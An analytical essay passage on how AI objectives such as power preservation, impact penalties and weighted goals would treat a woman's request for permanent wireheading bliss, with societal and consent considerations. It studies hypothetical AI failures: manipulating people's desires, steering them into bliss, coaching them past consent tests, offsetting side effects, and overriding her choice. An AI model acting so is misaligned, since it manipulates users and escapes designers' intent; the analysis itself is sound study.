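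Critics of choice sometimes argue that more freedom weakens communities in general. Schmidt has not seen good evidence for this, and notes that people also use their freedom to find and build relationships. This defence fits emigration much better than bliss, because an emigrant can make new friends, while a person in bliss only loses the ones she had.

### If many people chose it

A society can cope with losing one baker more easily than with losing half its adults. In the same paper on civilisational decline, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger warn that if wireheading became widespread, people could stop working, having children and looking after their own health. They point to the American opioid crisis, which by their figures killed 49,000 people in 2017. Societies have coped with addictions so far, they argue, because these spread slowly or affected only a small part of the population.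 They fear that new methods of stimulation could spread as information alone, too fast for laws and customs to adapt.

Turchin and Denkenberger think wireheading alone is very unlikely to cause extinction, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at once, but that it could contribute to a collapse with several causes. They argue that a technique would be dangerous on a global scale if it were easy to use, seemed harmless at first, drew people in gradually and gave users a reason to recruit others. Permanent bliss might be easy to obtain from an AI, but it fits the rest of the list poorly. A person who chooses it can see from the start what she is giving up, gives it up in a single step, and can't recruit anyone afterwards. Their case is therefore stronger against an addictive stimulant that leaves people able to function.

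The effect on births is harder to dismiss. If one person in twenty in each generation entered bliss before having children, and everyone else had just enough children to replace themselves, the population would shrink by about 40% in ten generations. Turchin and Denkenberger expect natural selection to favour people who resist artificial rewards, though it might act too slowly to help.

Much of the economic objection to wireheading depends on scarcity, because someone who takes the reward without doing any useful work lives on what others produce. This objection would disappear if intelligent machines could supply practically unlimited wealth. But Turchin and Denkenberger expect the same machines to increase demand for wireheading, since people with a basic income and no job would have more time for cheap pleasures. Even then, wealth would not replace the people in bliss as parents, friends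 or voters. They would also depend entirely on machines, which fewer people would be left to supervise.

In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger argue that because Nozick's experience machine has a plug, each person decides only whether to connect herself, and nobody has to ask what kind of world to build. They imagine a version without a plug, a network of smart devices that covers the Earth and keeps everybody as happy as possible at the lowest cost. The cheapest method might be to make people want very little. Frischmann and Selinger object that each generation has a duty to pass on the ideals and institutions it inherits.

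One woman's choice of bliss hardly affects that inheritance, but if most of a generation chose it, few people would be left to pass the inheritance on. Frischmann and Selinger also want a world in which people can follow different ideas of a good life, which seems to support letting her choose bliss as long as few others do.

Emigration shows how serious a loss to society has to be to justify stopping people from leaving. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, largely because so many skilled workers were leaving, and few people defend that now. Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving after Russia invaded in 2022, and many people accepted this as an emergency measure. If permanent bliss threatened a society's survival, a similar restriction might be reasonable, but its justification would depend on how many people were choosing bliss, and it would end if that number fell.

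### How an AI would add up the effects

An AI that aggregates power over a population can count these effects. With the settings used earlier, each person who can be sure of *n* goals adds 1/*n* to a total penalty. If a friend loses two of her eight goals because they needed the woman's help, the total rises by 1/6 − 1/8, or about 0.04. If a child could attain four goals with her mother's care but only two without it, the total rises by 0.25, six times as much. The formula gives more weight to the dependant, roughly as the law does, but only because the child had fewer options to begin with, and it ignores what anybody owes her.

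The woman's own loss is larger than either, at 0.875. Matching it would take 21 friends who each lose two goals. In a small group, an AI with this objective would therefore refuse her because of her own loss, and the effects on others would hardly matter.

A large population changes the result. If the AI follows a general rule of granting such requests, everybody has a ninth option, and the penalty for each person who doesn't use it falls from 1/8 to 1/9. The reductions for 63 such people balance the loss from one person in bliss, so the rule improves the total as long as fewer than one person in 64 is in bliss. Small gains to many people can therefore outweigh the protection that Heitzig and Potham give to a person's last bit of choice.

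The option of permanent bliss adds to people's power only if they can attain it, and they can't if the AI turns away whoever asks. The AI would score even higher if it could keep the option open to everyone and still refuse them, but it can't do both. It would have to commit to granting bliss to those who ask, and keep that commitment when the woman arrived.

This calculation can also include the losses to others. Suppose people's original eight goals become less attainable in proportion to the share of people in bliss, so that if a tenth are in bliss, everyone else can attain the equivalent of 7.2 goals. Suppose also that, instead of scoring the woman at 0 bits, the AI leaves her score at the 3 bits she had before bliss was on offer, on the grounds that the loss was hers to accept.

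| Score of a person in bliss | Losses to others | Largest share in bliss before the rule does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | Ignored | 1 in 64 |
| 0 bits | Counted | About 1 in 71 |
| 3 bits | Counted | 1 in 8 |
| 3 bits | Ignored | No limit |

The first two limits are almost the same, so under the metric as Heitzig and Potham designed it, a cap would mainly protect people from their own choices. The cap of one in eight is solely for the sake of others, and it would let the woman choose bliss unless a great many people had already done so. The exact figure means little because it depends on how much everyone else loses with each departure. If they lost twice as much, the cap would be one in 16.

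A cap also has to leave some places open, because once it was full, everyone outside would have lost both the ninth option and some of their former companions. A waiting list would preserve part of the option's value. With a ten-year wait and a discount factor of 0.99 per year, bliss would count as about four-fifths of an option, and the cap would fall from one in eight to about one in ten.

Someone would also have to decide who got the places. An AI that scored people in bliss at 0 bits would favour applicants with few other goals, because it would count their losses as the smallest. Many of these applicants would be ill, poor or dependent on others, and Velleman expects such people to come under pressure to justify refusing. A lottery among applicants would not favour them for having less to lose, but it would not reduce the pressure to apply.

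## Designs that would respect the choice, and what each gives up

An AI that weighs people's later power blocks the woman because it scores a loss she chooses almost the same as a loss somebody forces on her. Designers who think the choice should be hers could change what the AI counts, which losses it is responsible for, or who makes the final decision. A second case helps show what each change gives up. In it, an AI steers people into bliss for its own benefit, perhaps because they need little care and never complain.

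### Counting options only at the moment of choice

The simplest change is to set γ_r, the weight on later power, to zero. The AI then considers only how many goals the woman can attain right now, and bliss is a ninth goal that raises her power from 3 bits to 3.17.

This alone doesn't get her what she asks for. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the AI scores each action by the state that follows it. Giving her a working switch leads to a state with nine attainable goals, while carrying out the procedure leads to a state with only one, which scores 0 bits even if the AI ignores everything after it. An AI that decides afresh at every step would therefore never perform the procedure, and it would take back a switch she was about to press. In the confirmation model, the AI obeys only because it has bound itself beforehand. The designers would have to let the AI make binding promises, or have it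 build a switch it cannot take back.

Such an AI would not push a person into bliss in a single step, because that would immediately reduce her options. It would also gain nothing by making her want bliss. But it ignores later harm. It would give her an implant that nobody can remove if the implant added one option today, even if it put her into bliss against her will next week. Nor would this objective stop an AI that had a separate reason to steer people into bliss, if it did so slowly.

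### Charging the AI only for losses it causes

The designers could keep the weight on later power and make the AI answer only for what it does itself. AI researchers already have a tool for this, the *impact penalty*, which they subtract from an AI's reward when it disrupts the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the AI's total reward as

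task reward − β × d

*d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. With the paper's own measure, *relative reachability*, the AI checks how much harder each possible state is to reach now than it would be from the baseline. It then averages these reductions in reachability, counting any gain as zero. The measure covers what the AI itself can reach, so designers would have to adapt it to cover what the woman can reach. Putting her into bliss would then make eight of her nine goals unreachable, so *d* would be 8/9, or about 0.89, out of a maximum of 1.

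Once bliss is on offer, the widower can no longer garden without having turned it down. Relative reachability also counts this loss, which the power metric misses, because a gain never cancels a reduction elsewhere under relative reachability.

The choice of baseline decides how the AI treats a woman who goes to somebody else for bliss. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square. When the baseline was the world as it stood at the start, agents using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened without the agent, they left the customer's meal alone. The same contrast applies to the woman:

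| Baseline | A clinic across town offers her bliss | The AI is the only supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the AI started work | Stops her | Declines |
| The world if the AI had never acted | Leaves her alone | Declines |
| The world if the AI had skipped only its latest action | Leaves her alone | Declines |

The last column assumes that the reward for granting her request is smaller than the penalty.

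Using a world in which the AI never acted as the baseline creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In a second test, a vase rides along a belt towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. One penalty that caused this was the absolute form of attainable utility, from a method called attainable utility preservation. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains that this method penalises any change, including an improvement, in how well the AI could pursue a set of other aims. An AI with that penalty and that baseline might free a man from bliss that somebody had forced on him, and then have a reason to put him back. *Low impact agency* (2023)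 adds that reversing a change long afterwards can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it, as the man would have if he had married after being freed.

Comparing each action with skipping it removes the incentive to offset, because the AI is penalized only once, when it acts. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well in the restaurant, the vase test and a test with a movable box. These test worlds are tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

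Under this baseline, the AI is never penalized for doing nothing, so it can always decline. Assisting the woman incurs a penalty of 0.89β if nobody else would, but almost none if the clinic would have treated her the same day, because she ends up in bliss either way. The AI is therefore more willing to help her when she could get the treatment elsewhere than when she depends on it.

Philosophers disagree about how to define harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a counterfactual account, on which a decision harms someone only if she would have been better off without it, from a causal account, on which it harms her if it causes the harm. If she would otherwise get bliss from the clinic, an AI that supplies it does no harm on the first account but may do harm on the second. Neither account determines whether bliss leaves her worse off.

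The designers could also make her request worth more to the AI. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to break eggs for an omelette but not to break a vase that is in its way, and they rely on the size of the task reward to separate the two. If granting a request earns 10, the AI assists when β is 10, because the penalty for bliss is 8.9, but declines when β is 30, because the penalty is 26.7. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original version of attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose this weight for a desired level of safety. Rewarding the AI for every request it grants also gives it a reason to get people to ask.

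The baseline protects least against steering. Suppose the AI makes fifty remarks over a year, and each raises the chance that she goes to the clinic by one percentage point. If the AI foresees this, its penalty is about 0.009β for each remark and 0.44β in total. If it doesn't, it is never penalized, because once she has made up her mind, she would go to the clinic even if the AI did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that puts a vase on the belt. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. They solve this by comparing the whole futures that follow from acting and from not acting, but they used a perfect model of a small grid to do so, and nobody has such a model of a person's mind.

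They also point out that doing nothing can be a terrible baseline. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, if an AI is keeping a patient alive, doing nothing means she dies. Compared with her death, putting her into bliss without asking takes away none of her options.

### Forbidding the AI to remove options

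A firm rule would avoid the need to decide how much weight to give a lost option. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls such rules "side constraints". They forbid a person from doing something but don't require him to stop others from doing it. An AI under such a rule could not take away people's options, but it would have no duty to stop people from giving them up.

Heitzig and Potham discuss a different way to use power as a constraint. Their version permits an action only if people's expected long-term power would be at least as high as if their present power lasted forever. The AI could help its user in other ways within that limit. With eight goals and γ_r at 0.99, the total penalty may not exceed 12.5. If the woman is about to enter bliss at the clinic, standing aside leads to a total of about 100, so the AI may not stand aside. If it also cannot stop her, none of its actions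 is permissible. The AI could let her go only if its designers left what people do to themselves out of the calculation.

With that change, the rule forbids the AI from locking the clinic door, because that would take away her option of choosing bliss. But if the AI still tries to maximise her later power, it can use any method that doesn't remove an option. It would probably argue against bliss at every opportunity.

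The rule also needs exceptions, since taking a knife from a toddler or stopping a kidnapper removes an option. The designers would presumably let the AI intervene when one person takes away another's options by force. They would then have to decide whether it could also stop a sect leader who persuades his followers to choose permanent bliss.

If the AI is the only supplier, whether it removes an option depends on who performs the last act. The AI removes the woman's eight goals if it operates on her, but she gives them up herself if it builds a machine and she presses the button. This difference is small, and a steering AI could exploit it by spending months talking someone into bliss and then handing her the button, without ever removing an option. To prevent this, the designers would have to count manipulation as removing options, which requires a test for manipulation.

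### Weighting goals by what she probably wants

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground between ignoring people's wishes and serving them. The AI would start out ignorant of people's goals and form beliefs about them from what it observes. It would then use an average over goals, weighted by how likely each one is, instead of the plain sum. By changing how fast the AI learns and unlearns, designers could move it gradually from only empowering people to only assisting them.

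In the standard case, suppose bliss has weight *w* and her other eight goals share the remaining 1 − *w*. With the same simplifications as before, the penalty for each period is 1 divided by the total weight of the goals she can attain. Suppose also that γ_r is 0.9 and that she is sure to accept at once.

- If the AI makes no offer, each period costs 1/(1 − *w*), for a total of 10/(1 − *w*).
- If the AI makes the offer, the first period costs 1, because she can attain all nine goals. Every later period costs 1/*w*, because only bliss remains. The total is 1 + 9/*w*.

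The AI makes the offer if

1 + 9/w < 10/(1 − w)

which holds when *w* is above about 0.49. With γ_r at 0.99, the limit is just under 0.5. Roughly speaking, the AI offers bliss once it thinks she is as likely to want bliss as to want all her other goals put together. The number of those other goals no longer matters, as it did under the plain sum.

The calculation treats her acceptance as certain even when the AI doubts that she wants bliss. If she accepts only when she wants bliss, so that the chance of acceptance is also *w*, the limit falls to about 0.36.

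Above the limit, the AI would make the offer but still prefer her to keep it open and never accept, so it would have a reason to talk her out of accepting. With *w* at 0.6, the total is 16 if she accepts and 10 if she never does.

Vivek Myers and colleagues go part of the way towards this design in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They measure effective empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence the future given how she actually behaves, whereas channel capacity measures the most influence her actions could have. Their measure is meant to help people reach the states they want rather than every possible state. In one test, the assistant worked in a simulated kitchen with a program trained to imitate human players. The assistant had no model of the program's goals but still followed its lead. Although one pot was nearly full, the assistant waited for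 the program to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot.

For a single choice, effective empowerment shrinks as the woman makes up her mind. If she is equally likely to choose any of her eight goals, she has 3 bits. If there is a 90% chance that she will choose bliss and the eight goals share the rest equally, she has about 0.8 bits. If she is certain to choose bliss, she has 0 bits and loses none by entering it. Effective empowerment therefore favours letting a resolute person enter bliss, but it also gives the AI a reason to keep her undecided, as the measure of immediate choice did in the hallway experiments.

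Myers and colleagues acknowledge the wider conflict with the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. They don't want an assistant to obstruct the family, but they offer no method for determining when it should allow such a choice.

Once the AI weights goals by what people want, its result depends on its estimate of their wishes, and it can improve that result by changing the wishes. Suppose a man has eight ordinary goals and an even chance of attaining each. With ζ at 2 and almost no weight on bliss, the AI's penalty is 4 per period, or 40 in total. If the AI persuades him that bliss is all he wants and then supplies it, the penalty falls to 1 per period, or 10 in total. Under the plain sum, doing this would have made the AI's result much worse. The weighting therefore brings back the danger that Muehlhauser and Helm described,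 in which a machine rewrites people's desires into ones that are easy to satisfy.

The designers could remove this incentive by having the AI judge the man's future according to his current wishes. The AI would then ignore every genuine change of mind, including any he reached without its help.

### Counting a ban as a loss

Begon, who defines capabilities as control over domains of life, suggests a different fix. If the woman's control over her own options matters, the AI should count a ban as a loss of that control.

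Suppose the designers subtract *b* bits from her power in every period in which somebody else decides whether she may give up her options. With γ_r at 0.9, the total penalty is about 9.1 for letting her enter bliss at once and 1.25 × 2^b for an ordinary life under the ban, so the AI lets her enter only if *b* is above about 2.9 bits. With γ_r at 0.99, the threshold rises to about 2.99 bits, and she has only 3 to begin with. The designers would have to treat a ban on one procedure as nearly as bad as losing all her power. It would be odd to say that the ban leaves her with almost no control over her life, even if it is a serious wrong.

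So adding control to the sum doesn't work unless the designers let it override the sum. Begon would not ask an AI to maximise control anyway. She says people are entitled to specific capabilities, not to as many as possible. Her list includes control over one's health but not the means to buy a Stradivarius. Whether anyone is entitled to a supply of permanent bliss would depend on which domains people agree to call central.

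The designers could also count the woman as keeping control while she is in bliss, because her carers are following her instructions. She would then keep her 3 bits after the procedure, and the AI would have no reason to stop her. But an AI designed to protect people's scores would then have a reason to get people to sign such instructions. Illness, poverty or an accident can lower a person's score in ordinary life, while in bliss she would keep her full score for as long as the machines ran. Whether this protected anyone would depend on how freely they had signed.

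### Trials and scheduled returns

Another group of designs keeps the same metric but changes the procedure. The woman first waits, then tries bliss for a fixed period. A timer then returns her to an ordinary mood, even if she wants to stay in bliss, and somebody asks whether she wants to continue.

An option-preserving AI might favor the trials. While she is in bliss, her eight goals are only delayed, so each keeps most of its value. If the discount factor for delay is 0.99 per week and ζ is 2, she has 3.02 bits at the start of a six-week spell and 2.99 at the start of a seven-week spell, compared with 3 bits in her ordinary life. On these numbers, an AI that would block permanent bliss would supply it for six weeks at a time, as long as she was certain to return and could still pursue her goals afterwards. In practice she would lose some of those goals, because jobs and friendships do not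 always survive an absence.

If she has to keep returning for review throughout her life, she can spend most of her years in bliss but never gets the permanence she asked for. If bliss becomes permanent after some number of reviews, the designers have to make the AI honour her choice at the last one, since the metric would still count permanence as a heavy loss. They also have to fix the number in advance, or the reviews become another endless delay.

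The reviews also need a rule for when she wants one thing during bliss and another in her ordinary mood. During a trial, she may beg the carers to cancel her return, then say a week later, in her ordinary mood, that she never wants to go back to bliss. A reasonable rule is that she can end the bliss in either state but extend it only in her ordinary one. If she stops, she can start again, while continuing may lead to a step that nobody can undo. In her ordinary mood, she can also compare bliss with her other goals, which she may be unable to do during it. If she had agreed to the returns beforehand, her protests against them would not count as a refusal, much as a patient with mania may ask her doctors in advance to treat her over her later objections.

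This rule assumes that her ordinary mood comes back. If the trial leaves her with a craving, her answer at the review will come from someone the trial has changed. The carers could wait for the craving to pass, but nobody has ever been in this state, so nobody knows how long that would take. If the craving never passed, the trial would have destroyed her ability to consent to anything further.

Repeated reviews filter out passing wishes. Suppose a steady person says yes at 98% of reviews and a wavering one at 70%, and each must say yes five times in a row. About 90% of steady people would pass, but only about 17% of wavering ones. This works only if the answers are independent. An AI that talks to someone every day can renew its influence before each review, and all five answers will be the same. The AI should therefore neither propose the trials nor conduct the reviews, and ideally it would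 not be that person's companion between reviews.

### Replacing the metric with written rules

AI companies already give their assistants written principles that rely on judgement instead of a calculation. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should weigh welfare against autonomy, and generally lean towards autonomy, when someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves. Similarly, under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant may suggest a better approach when a legal choice could hurt the person making it, but should ultimately respect their decision, with a possible exception for self-harm.

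If permanent bliss were legal, an assistant that followed these principles might explain what the woman would lose, say that it was worried, and then help her or tell her where to go. It would have no reason to stop her. But developers write such passages with dangerous sports or risky diets in mind, where a person accepts some chance of harm to do something she values. The woman accepts the certain loss of eight goals. An assistant could reasonably class that with suicide and apply the exception for self-harm. But bliss, unlike death, leaves her with pleasure, so the wording doesn't make clear whether the exception applies. Because the principles depend on what is legal, legislators would make part of the decision, and they may be better placed to make it than a company.

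Written rules can treat steering people separately from assisting them, which a single score cannot easily do. A developer could write that an assistant must never suggest permanent bliss, must answer questions about it accurately, and must refer any request for it to a person. Anthropic's constitution treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The public can read such rules and argue for changes. But a trained model may interpret a rule differently than its developer intended, or fail to follow it. For example, it may steer people while sincerely classifying what it does as honest advice.

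### The weight on the test of consent

An AI that ignores later losses needs no test of consent, but it gives up most of the protection it offers. Any design that exempts only voluntary losses needs such a test. Its designers have to know whether the AI's remarks produced a person's wish for bliss, whether she wants bliss, whether she signed freely, or whether her answers at the reviews are her own. Her protection then depends on whichever question they choose, instead of on the ban on removing options.

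How much harm this design does depends on how often its test fails. Suppose 1,000 people ask for permanent bliss, 200 of them freely and 800 because of pressure, a craving or an AI's influence. A good test might pass 90% of the first group and only 5% of the second. Then 180 people would get what they freely chose, and 40 would enter bliss by mistake and never be able to leave. Compared with a total ban, the test does more good than harm only if one mistaken entry is less than 4.5 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. Someone who values personal sovereignty as highly as Feinberg does may accept those mistakes, but someone who thinks a mistaken entry is as bad as a death probably won't.

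These figures also assume that nobody is trying to beat the test. An AI that wants people in bliss could coach them to describe what they are giving up, answer the best objections and repeat their request calmly every few months. AI systems can already out-argue skilled human persuaders, and the people they coached might believe their own answers. If coaching raised the second group's pass rate from 5% to 50%, 400 people would enter bliss by mistake, twice as many as had chosen it freely.

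A total ban cannot fail in this way, because an AI gains nothing by manufacturing consent if no consent is accepted. The ban protects all 800 people in the second group, but it also refuses the 200 in the first, including the woman in the standard case.
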